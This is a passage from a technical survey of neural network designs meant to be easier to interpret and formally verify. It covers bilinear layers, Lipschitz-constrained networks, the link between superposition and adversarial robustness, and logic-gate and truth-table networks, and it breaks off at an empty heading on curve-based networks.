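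A single neuron with **w** = (1, 1) and **v** = (1, −1) computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Both rows of the matrix **wv**ᵀ are (1, −1). Averaging it with its transpose gives a matrix Q with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The eigenvectors of Q are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue −1, so the neuron computes x₁² − x₂². The eigenvectors separate the two inputs, which both weight vectors mix.

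### What the eigenvectors showed

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) applied this analysis to small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For each class, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. The two largest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 matched its top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched its lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors also picked out stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. The researchers used those pixels to design misleading inputs without running the network.

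Pearce and colleagues also tried a known puzzle in which researchers had to work out the secret rule behind a network's labels. The rule was whether an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found the picture in its leading eigenvector. They could not apply the method to the original network, so the result is more informative about bilinear layers than about the puzzle.

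A single eigenvector can still have several meanings. Squaring removes the sign, so a pattern and its negative produce the same output. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of this work, reports that the images that most activated the top eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector probably cancelled the error. Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to each other, even if the network's real features are not.

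For language models, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in the input and output of a bilinear layer. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they studied an output feature that makes words like "good" more likely after "not". According to its matrix, this feature depends on a negation feature combined with one that would otherwise predict words like "bad", and neither has much effect alone. When the output feature was active, an approximation from two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with its strength. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, but in three models of up to 335 million parameters, most features had a correlation above 0.75 with their two-eigenvector approximations.

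A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variation, so the smaller eigenvectors still matter. The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed. An interpreter can work out from the weights exactly how the layer combines its inputs, but still needs data to find out which directions are worth explaining.

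### Cost and later work

Bilinear layers reduce capability only slightly. After the same number of passes through the stories, a bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and a SwiGLU model 1.321. The SwiGLU model could reach the bilinear model's loss with 6% fewer passes. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing its activation function during further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same training without the conversion.

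*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) also replaces the softmax in attention. At 500 million parameters, this model needed about 4% more data to match an ordinary one. Allowing for weaknesses in the comparison, Riggs puts the true difference between 15% worse and 10% better. Even a 15% disadvantage is tiny compared with that of weight-sparse transformers, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones.

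If every layer of a network is bilinear or uses this kind of attention, its output is a polynomial in its inputs. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) extends the weight-based analysis to stacks of bilinear layers. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) builds on that work by computing a similarity score for two polynomial networks from their weights. The score is 1 exactly when one network's output is a fixed positive multiple of the other's for every input, and checking this needs no solver. A score below 1 describes an average over random inputs, so two networks with a very high score could still disagree badly on a rare input.

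They tested the score by planting a backdoor in a one-layer classifier of house numbers. A small black diamond in the corner made the network classify images as "9" in 96% of cases, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed normal. They measured how sharply each method separated versions of the network saved before and after the backdoor was added. Comparing outputs on ordinary images gave a separation of 0.09, while the weight-based score gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for the digit 9. An auditor without an earlier, clean copy of the network could not make this comparison.

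Few researchers work on this so far. The 2026 survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* lists only three substantive works on interpretability and calls it one of the least developed areas.

### SoLU in a solver

A verifier can split a ReLU into two linear cases. SoLU, which multiplies x by softmax(x), is curved, so no number of splits will make it linear, and exact piecewise-linear methods don't apply. Each output of a SoLU layer also depends on every neuron in the layer. Replacing the softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, would not make SoLU piecewise linear, because the layer would still multiply the result by x.

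A solver can still enclose the curves between straight lines, but the exponentials and the division make loose bounds likely. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with an input between 0 and 1. The first neuron's output is at most 0.73, reached when its own input is 1 and the other is 0. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction separately. Dividing the largest possible numerator, 2.72, by the smallest possible denominator, 2, gives an upper limit of 1.36. Rewriting the output as x₁/(1 + exp(x₂ − x₁)) gives the correct limit of 0.73, so the tightness of the bounds depends on how the function is written for the solver.

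The cancellation in LayerNorm should also help, because a solver that checks only the final answer could replace SoLU with x·exp(x), which treats each neuron separately. The solver would still have to handle the division in LayerNorm. This is an inference from the algebra, as no one appears to have published an attempt to verify a SoLU network.

The closest evidence comes from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Its method, GenBaB, is part of the α,β-CROWN solver and handles curved functions, multiplication and division. GenBaB calculates where to split each curve in advance, because zero is not always the best place. It chooses the points that leave the least area between the lines that enclose the curve.

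The table shows how many of 100 CIFAR-10 problems it proved for each four-layer network, with changes of up to 1/255. Shi and colleagues had already removed the easy problems and those with known counterexamples.

| Activation function | Neurons per layer | Proved without splitting | Proved with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 500 | 16 | 24 |
| GeLU | 100 | 44 | 82 |
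| GeLU | 500 | 27 | 39 |
| Sine | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine | 500 | 4 | 22 |

Splitting clearly works on curved functions, but less well in wide layers. None of these functions lowers one neuron's output when another neuron's input rises, as softmax does. The same study includes small vision transformers, which contain a softmax as well as ReLUs. On one of them, GenBaB raised the number of proofs from 1 to 49, out of 67 problems that might have been provable. Splitting only the ReLUs already gave 47 proofs, so this is weak evidence that splitting helps much with a softmax.

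### One bilinear layer in a solver

A bilinear layer has no exponentials, and its worst case over one kind of input set is easy to compute exactly. The worst-case claim is derived from standard optimisation theory, not from a reported experiment on the networks of Pearce and colleagues.

Take a network with one bilinear layer, and let *m* be the correct class's score minus that of a rival. The network is robust against that rival if *m* stays positive. Suppose the allowed inputs form a Euclidean ball, which contains every point within a straight-line distance *r* of the original input **x**₀. Write dᵢ for the size of a change along eigenvector *i*, and gᵢ for the slope of *m* in that direction at **x**₀. Then

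m(**x**₀ + **d**) = m(**x**₀) + Σᵢ (gᵢdᵢ + λᵢdᵢ²), with Σᵢ dᵢ² ≤ r²

Minimising this is called a trust-region problem. When the worst input lies on the surface of the ball, it satisfies dᵢ = −gᵢ / (2(λᵢ + μ)), where μ is a single unknown number that is at least zero and large enough that no λᵢ + μ is negative. Raising μ shrinks every dᵢ, so a computer can search for the μ that gives a change of length *r*. The special case where the slope along the lowest eigenvector is zero needs one extra step.

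For x₁² − x₂² around (1, 0.2) with a radius of 0.5, the search gives μ ≈ 1.62. The function's lowest value in the ball is about 0.11, near (0.62, 0.52), which proves that it is positive throughout. The solver uses the same eigenvectors that an interpreter would read, so here they serve both verification and interpretation.

The eigenvectors can also provide a guarantee of how accurate a simplified explanation is. Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could prove limits on a layer's output by measuring the weights that a circuit leaves out. If we keep the main eigenvectors and drop the rest, the error for an input of length *R* is at most *R*² times the largest absolute value among the dropped eigenvalues. This bound covers one layer and one output direction.

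With the more usual limit on each pixel, the input set is a box. Unlike a ball, a box changes when rotated, and its sides usually don't line up with the eigenvectors, so the problem no longer separates into one term per eigenvector. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the minimum lies at a corner, and the number of corners doubles with each added pixel. Minimising a general quadratic function over a box is NP-hard.

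*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) presents a branch-and-bound solver for verifying polynomial networks. For each input xᵢ, which ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the solver adds α(xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ) to the function it is minimizing. These terms are never positive within the input ranges, so the new function never exceeds the original. A large enough α also makes the new function bowl-shaped, so its minimum is easy to find and gives a valid lower limit for the original. If that limit is not enough to decide whether the property holds, the solver splits the widest input range in half and tries again on each part.

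When x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the minimum of x₁² − x₂² is −1. Interval bounds on the factors x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ give a lower bound of −4. The new method gives −2 with α = 1 for both inputs, and exactly −1 if α can be zero for x₁.

On small quadratic classifiers of CIFAR-10 images, the method took about one second per image at a limit of 1/255, compared with 250 seconds for Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. The next table gives results for larger networks. Its last column is the share of images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any sound solver could verify.

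| Degree of the polynomial | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Proved robust | Most that could be proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/255 | 63.5% | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| 2 | 2/255 | 63.5% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 1/255 | 62.6% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 2/255 | 62.6% | 16.5% | 30.5% |

Interval bounds alone verified no images in any of these cases. Proofs are therefore possible on small quadratic networks despite the theoretical hardness, but the method leaves many more images unresolved at degree 4 and a perturbation radius of 2/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say it does not scale to high degrees. Their networks were also much less accurate than good CIFAR-10 classifiers.

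### Why depth hurts both

Each additional bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so two layers give degree 4 and three give degree 8. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, calculate how this affects an exact solver. To find the nearest input at which two classes tie, their method computes every point where the distance could be smallest. It counts complex solutions as well as real ones, because the algebra provides no way to separate them in advance.

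For networks that square each neuron, with three inputs and layers at least that wide, the number of candidates is 6 for one layer, 52 for two and 456 for three. Narrower layers reduce it somewhat. With 784 inputs, one layer gives 1,568 candidates, which is manageable, but the same formula gives about 10³⁷⁴ for two. Only some of the candidates are real inputs, but that doesn't help a method that has to compute them all. Bilinear layers are closely related, since the product of two sums is a difference of two squares.

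The problem is worse in transformers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that one layer of their polynomial attention has degree 5. Adding a bilinear layer raises the degree to 10, so six such blocks could reach a degree of a million. Pearce and colleagues' language models avoid this only because they keep ordinary attention, which still uses a softmax.

Depth also makes polynomial networks harder to interpret. In a two-layer network, each eigenvector of the second layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the first, so the number to read grows exponentially with the number of layers. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg doubt that the full decomposition will be useful for large models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid this growth in their similarity score by computing its average one layer at a time. No equivalent method is known for the worst case, so comparing deep polynomial networks is easier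 than proving something about one of them.

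## Limits on sensitivity and what they do to features

A solver splits cases because it lacks a bound on how sharply a network's output can change. A designer can instead limit that sensitivity from the start. Sensitivity is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Once the designer knows this constant, they can prove robustness for an input by running the network once, without a solver. Networks with a small constant also tend to have clearer saliency maps, and there is some evidence that robustness reduces superposition. However, that evidence comes mainly from adversarially trained networks, which resist attacks but are often hard to verify.

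### A proof from one run of the network

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the proof for distances measured in a straight line. Let L be the network's Lipschitz constant. If an input moves by a distance *d*, the list of class scores moves by at most L·*d*. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. In the worst case, one score falls while the other rises by the same amount, which shrinks the margin by √2·L·*d*. The label therefore cannot change within

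radius = margin / (√2·L)

Suppose L is 1 and the two highest scores are 0.80 and 0.46. The margin is 0.34, so the radius is 0.24. The proof guarantees that every input within that distance gets the same label, however many neurons switch on or off, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

A large margin means little if L is unknown. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the image was enough to remove it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image. A change of that size moves each colour value by about one step in 255 if it is spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, or moves a single value by about 61 steps if it is all applied there.

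The simplest way to find a value for L is to multiply the constants of the layers. The constant of a layer's weights is the most they can stretch any vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. The product is never less than the network's true constant, but it can be far greater. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 100. This makes the certified radius 100 times too small.

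For the earlier two-neuron network, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the product of the layer constants equals the network's exact constant, L. Each layer has a constant of √2, so L is 2. Because the sign of f gives the answer, the radius is the score f divided by L. At (1, 0.2), f is 0.4 and the radius is 0.2, which is the distance to (1, 0), where f reaches zero. At (−0.1, 0.3), f is 0.2 and the radius is 0.1, but the true distance is 0.14 because f changes more slowly there than L allows.

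### Layers that cannot stretch

To keep the product close to the true constant, most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A stack of such layers has a constant of 1, and no layer shrinks a signal that another has to enlarge.

One method adds a penalty that grows as a layer's weight matrix gets further from orthogonal. Training minimizes this penalty together with the classification loss, so the weights end up only approximately orthogonal. A stricter method trains an unrestricted matrix θ and converts it into an orthogonal one, for example by computing the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 by 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains one free number, and the result is a rotation whose angle is that number. The conversion guarantees the limit, but it must run for every layer at every training step.

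*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds the restriction into the optimiser instead. The weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each training step uses a matrix exponential to move them along the set of orthogonal matrices. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. After each pass through the data, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

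Convolutions, the small sliding filters in most image classifiers, are harder to restrict. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel filter, applied to an image whose edges wrap around, preserves all distances between inputs only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with one-position shifts of some channels and use orthogonal matrices for the rest of the mixing.

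A network with orthogonal weights that is easy to certify through its Lipschitz constant could still be very hard to certify with interval bounds. For example, a 100 by 100 orthogonal matrix can have 0.1 or −0.1 in every position. It preserves the length of every vector, but the width of interval bounds depends only on the absolute values of the weights, so the bounds become ten times as wide after each such layer.

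### Accuracy and reliability

Limiting a network's sensitivity doesn't by itself reduce accuracy. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant, L, changes that constant to 1 without changing any label. But this also divides the margins by L, so the certificates don't improve. The loss of accuracy comes from training the network to have large margins while its sensitivity is limited.

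Until recently, most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a radius of 1, their certified accuracy was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks, and larger models still did better.

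More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies activations together.

The proofs are only as reliable as the program that computes L. Some programs estimate the most a matrix can stretch a vector with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test of one published certifier that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust within a distance of 1.58, although attacks found counterexamples within that distance. They add that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, its guarantee depends on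 rounding during training as well as in the final calculation.

### Why robust networks have clearer saliency maps

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the clearer maps with a linear classifier. It multiplies an image **x** by weights **z** and decides from the sign of the sum. The distance from the image to the decision boundary is

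|**x**·**z**| / ‖**z**‖

where ‖**z**‖ is the length of **z**. The weights are also the classifier's saliency map, so this distance is greatest when the map is a scaled copy of the image. For a two-pixel image (3, 4), the weights (1, 0) put the boundary at a distance of 3. The weights (0.6, 0.8), which are proportional to the image, put it at 5, the most possible.

A ReLU network is linear near an input except for an added constant, which weakens the relationship between its robustness and how well its saliency maps align with the images. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with increasingly strong penalties on the slope of the loss, then measured this alignment. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both MNIST and ImageNet, though it levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, alignment and robustness were closely related on MNIST but not visibly related on ImageNet. A robust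 ImageNet classifier can therefore have clearer maps on average, even though the clarity of one map doesn't indicate how robust that answer is.

Alignment is also a flawed measure of interpretability. Etmann and colleagues point out that the black background of an MNIST digit consists of zeros, so it adds nothing to the product **x**·**z** even if the absence of strokes there affects the network's answer. A perfectly aligned map would be a copy of the whole image, so a reader could not tell from it which parts the network used.

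In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) studied networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They trained them with a loss based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. For two separate classes, they prove that the ideal network's gradient points towards the nearest input where the label changes. Following the gradient therefore shows which changes to an image would alter the answer. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the changes to a cat mainly involved its eye colour and nose size.

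The table compares saliency maps from these networks with maps from ordinary ones. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance a map gives to a group of pixels and the drop in the score when random noise replaces them. Instability measures how much the ranking of pixels changes between similar images, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity, ordinary | Instability, 1-Lipschitz | Instability, ordinary |
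|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Faces with or without a moustache | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Serrurier and colleagues also compared their ImageNet maps with a dataset of the image regions that people found important for recognising each object. Their maps matched people's choices better than the maps from more than 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to match those choices. The 1-Lipschitz network was 67% accurate, or 70% with twice as many parameters, compared with 75% for the ordinary network. Training took three to six times as long. The two kinds of network also differed in their losses and activation functions, so the limit on sensitivity may not be the only cause of the better maps.

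Even a clean saliency map does not show how a network computes its answer. The two-neuron network f and 2·ReLU(x₂) have identical saliency maps near (1, 0.2), although they compute their answers differently. Serrurier and colleagues themselves warn that an explanation can make sense to people without reflecting the evidence behind a prediction.

### How overlapping features help an attacker

Superposition connects sensitivity more directly to how a network represents features. In the earlier pentagon of five features, each feature's readout also responds to the other four, so an attacker can spread a change of length *d* over all five. With overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81, the readout can move by up to 1.58*d* before the ReLU (√(1 + 2·0.31² + 2·0.81²) ≈ 1.58). If the feature had its own dimension, the readout could move by at most *d*. In early experiments with toy networks, vulnerability to attack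 more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether attacks exploit this overlap. In a synthetic task where each class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attacks failed. When the network had to fit the classes into fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the changes predicted from the overlaps.

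They then trained vision transformers, which use attention to classify images, with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other eight classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but it isn't the only cause, because some attacks still succeeded in the networks with ten dimensions.

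### Does training against attacks reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for an effect in the opposite direction. They used a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. At each of 30 levels of sparsity, they trained one network normally and one on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The attacks changed an input by 10% of its length. The adversarially trained networks generally stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the adversarially trained network.

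They also examined ResNet-18 image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. Since nobody knows the true features of such a network, they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. That interpretation is reasonable but indirect, and the result does not show which features the network lost.

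Elimadi (2026) argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training discards features that are easy to disrupt. In the same kind of toy network, Elimadi strengthened 30 of the 100 features by multiplying their values by 6 and weakened the other 70 by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

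This result supports the explanation, but the set-up made such a result very likely. The attack's size is 10% of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. This makes the attack's size roughly 1, about five times the full strength of a weak feature, so an attack can easily erase or imitate one. Fragile features in a real network may be much harder to separate from useful ones. Even in the toy network, the 30 remaining features share 20 dimensions, so superposition is reduced but not eliminated.

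Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues found that the effect can reverse (*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, 2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on many image classifiers and calculated each feature's share of the total activation. They converted these shares into an effective number of features by taking the exponential of the shares' entropy. Four features with equal shares count as four, but they count as about 1.2 if one has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each.

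On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training up to doubled the number of features when the task had two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% when the task had ten. The effect also depended on the network's width. Among networks with a single hidden layer trained on MNIST, those with eight neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but grew as much as fourfold in the deep ones. This growth disappeared in a version a quarter as wide.

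Bereska and colleagues conclude that when networks are trained against attacks, those with spare capacity add defensive features and those without it lose some features. This fits the main trends, but on some three-class tasks, moderate attacks during training raised the number of features and stronger attacks lowered it. The researchers cannot explain this pattern.

### Fewer features, or better ones?

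The conflicting results may come largely from differences in spare capacity. A toy network that passes 100 features through 20 dimensions has no spare capacity. Its features are also fixed in advance, so it can't combine several fragile features into a sturdier one, and dropping features is one of the few ways it can become less sensitive. An image classifier can combine evidence from many pixels into a feature that small input changes barely affect, if it has enough capacity. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, might leave a ResNet-18 too little spare capacity, while CIFAR-10, with ten, leaves plenty in the deep layers.

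This explanation is tentative because the two ResNet-18 studies measured different things. Autoencoder error depends on how hard the activations are to reconstruct, and the effective number of features depends on how evenly activation is spread among the features. Neither directly measures the angles between features. A wide layer with unused dimensions could gain features without more overlap, so a higher count does not always mean more interference. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the results conflict.

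If Elimadi's explanation holds for real networks, part of the gain in readability comes with a loss of capability. The network has stopped using some of the information in its input, so an interpreter has fewer features to label. The discarded features may help the network answer correctly even if they mean nothing to a person. Gorton and Lewis expect this kind of trade-off because superposition lets a network imitate a larger one.

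Networks that gain features may avoid this loss, but an interpreter then has more features to label. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the new features may be closer to human concepts than the ones they replace. They did not test this, and their measure cannot distinguish a meaningful feature from a meaningless one.

### From robust networks to provable ones

All the superposition experiments used ordinary or adversarial training, neither of which is designed to make proofs easy. Brau and colleagues explain that robustness and ease of certification are logically independent. A linear classifier is trivial to certify even if tiny changes to its input alter its answers, and a network can resist every known attack even if there is no practical way to prove it robust. For example, CTBENCH's solver could not certify any of the ten images tested on a strong adversarially trained network. The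 superposition findings therefore apply only in part to networks built for verification.

In the pentagon, interval bounds add up the overlaps between features without letting any cancel, so they make the readout of a feature at least 3.2 times as wide as it would be if each feature had its own dimension. This suggests that training against interval bounds should discourage overlap, perhaps more strongly than training against attacks. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still store five features in two dimensions. However, the five readouts together can stretch a change by a factor of 2.5, so the network must scale them down until each feature registers at only 40% of its strength. Superposition therefore leaves smaller margins, which weaken the certificates.

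Other parts of these designs may do nothing to separate features. A square orthogonal matrix preserves angles, so it leaves the overlap between two features unchanged. Small weights could increase crowding. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between class overlaps and the side effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Certified training also favours small weights, so it might crowd features in the same way, even though its bounds penalise overlap. Orthogonal weights should avoid this problem because they don't shrink any direction.

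## Networks made of small readable functions

The designs in the earlier sections keep the ordinary neuron and change its weights, activation function or sensitivity. Other designs replace the neuron with something simple enough to read on its own, such as a logic gate, a short truth table or a curve on a graph. Gates and truth tables also suit SAT solvers, which work directly on logical formulas. A network of these parts may still be hard to read as a whole.

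### Logic gate networks

A logic gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. It assigns an output to each of the four possible input pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR and XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. In a logic gate network, each gate's inputs are two outputs of the previous layer. In the standard design, these connections are set at random before training and never change.

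The inputs must also be zeros and ones. A number such as age becomes a row of yes-or-no answers (over 20, over 30 and so on), and a category such as marital status gets one digit per option. The last layer has the same number of gates for each class, and the network picks the class with the most gates on.

Gradient descent can't switch a gate from AND to OR in small steps, so during training each gate computes a mixture of all 16 operations on values between 0 and 1. AND becomes *ab*, OR becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, and XOR becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, these give 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26. A softmax over 16 trainable numbers sets each operation's share of the mixture. After training, the program keeps only the operation with the largest share for each gate, so the finished network has no weights.

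Each gate then translates into a few clauses. For *c* = *a* AND *b*, the clauses are "not *c*, or *a*", "not *c*, or *b*" and "*c*, or not *a*, or not *b*". Together, the clauses for all the gates describe the network exactly as it runs, so a verifier doesn't have to bound any curves or account for rounding errors. Verification is still hard in the worst case, because gates can represent any 3-SAT formula.

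### Proving fairness for every pair of people

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tabular datasets about people, covering income, credit, law school and criminal justice. They checked global properties, which cover every possible pair of inputs rather than only the inputs close to a given one.

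Global fairness means that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, get the same label whenever the network is confident enough about one of them. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the output gates that are on. The SAT formula contains two copies of the network and can be satisfied only by a pair that breaks this rule. If no such pair exists, the network is fair at that confidence level. Kresse and colleagues repeated the check at different confidence levels to find the lowest at which the network was fair, to within 0.05.

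The search finished within the eight-hour limit for every network except the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Of those, one with 150 gates per layer did finish in the test of gender. German Credit has 16 features, while the other datasets have seven to nine. Each individual query on a network with 300 gates per layer for COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, took under ten seconds.

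Even when the search finishes, the network may still be unfair at some confidence levels. The safe level can be higher than any confidence the network reaches, in which case the guarantee applies to no inputs. Kresse and colleagues found such cases in their test of global robustness, which lets numerical features vary slightly. On the two-class income task, no input reached the safe level when each numerical feature could vary by four or five steps.

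The solver was generally faster on tasks with more classes and seemed to slow down as the number of numerical features grew. On the two-class income task, adding gates to the earlier layers slowed it only a little, but adding output gates slowed it substantially. But adding output gates also raised accuracy more, to 83.4%, compared with 82.6% when only the earlier layers grew.

The advantage over ordinary networks is plausible, but Kresse and colleagues did not compare the two experimentally. They cite a study of ordinary networks with similar accuracy on two of the tasks, in which a direct encoding settled only one network within three days. They could not reproduce the solving times of another study.

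### Rules from truth tables

Truth-table networks were first designed for verification. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023) adapted them for interpretability in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*. Each filter takes at most nine binary inputs and gives one binary output. It can use ordinary weights internally because a program can run it on every possible input, at most 2⁹ = 512, and record the outputs in a truth table. A standard algorithm then simplifies the table into a rule.

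In their example, one filter is on only for people who were born in the UK, not born in the US, did not go to university and are not married. Nobody is born in two countries, so the program can drop the condition about the US without changing the answer for any real person. The network adds up the votes of all its rules. Up to this point, the rule set gives exactly the same answers as the network.

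A further step merges rules that almost always agree or almost always disagree, so the result is no longer exact. On the Adult income dataset, the two simplifications together reduced the total size of the rules from 909 to 673 and accuracy from 84.6% to 84.2%.

The table compares two versions of the method with a generalised linear model that also adds up simple rules.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rules | Total size of rules |
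|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Truth-table, large | 68.7% | 42 | 4,893 |
| Compas | Truth-table, small | 66.4% | 13 | 155 |
| Compas | Generalised linear | 68.5% | 16 | 20 |
| Adult | Truth-table, large | 85.1% | 288 | 22,896 |
| Adult | Truth-table, small | 84.2% | 130 | 673 |
| Adult | Generalised linear | 85.2% | 16 | 23 |
| HELOC (credit) | Truth-table, large | 73.3% | 807 | 103,763 |
| HELOC (credit) | Truth-table, small | 72.7% | 82 | 574 |
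| HELOC (credit) | Generalised linear | 73.2% | 104 | 104 |

The large truth-table model for Adult has 18 times as many rules as the linear model and about the same accuracy. Benamira and colleagues concede that the linear model offers a better balance, although it can't handle more than two classes and failed on their largest datasets. On one of those datasets, with 23,689 genetic features, their method produced 9,472 rules.

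Some of the networks are small enough that reading them is useful. In one trained on the Adult dataset, a rule gives a point to anyone with more than 11 years of education, or with large enough investment gains or losses. Benamira and colleagues concluded from another rule that the model would probably work poorly in South America. They also edited the rules by hand, which raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6%.

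### Learning the connections as well

Random connections waste gates on unhelpful pairs of inputs. Yue and Jha (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, train the connections and the input thresholds as well as the gates. Training alternates between the gates' operations and the connections, holding one fixed while choosing the other. An algebra program then simplifies the resulting formulas.

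The method had the best average rank of eight methods tested on 20 tabular datasets. The table shows a few results, with accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary network | Gates, random connections | Gates, learned connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 2 | 62.3% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| Diabetes | 2 | 78.7% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Satellite images | 6 | 89.0% | 84.9% | 86.4% |
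| Human activity | 6 | 90.8% | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Letter | 26 | 94.7% | 42.2% | 69.1% |

The logic networks did well on several small medical datasets but fell far behind on recognising letters. Yue and Jha suggest that rules may not suit this task, since decision trees also did badly on it.

*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) describes the finished model as "a clear, human-readable logical formula". Yue and Jha's evidence is three diagrams of networks for cirrhosis, heart failure and liver disease. They report parameters and operations instead of rule counts. The liver networks had 98 parameters on average and the letter networks about 1,300, so the diagrams don't show that the larger networks are readable.

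### Networks made of curves

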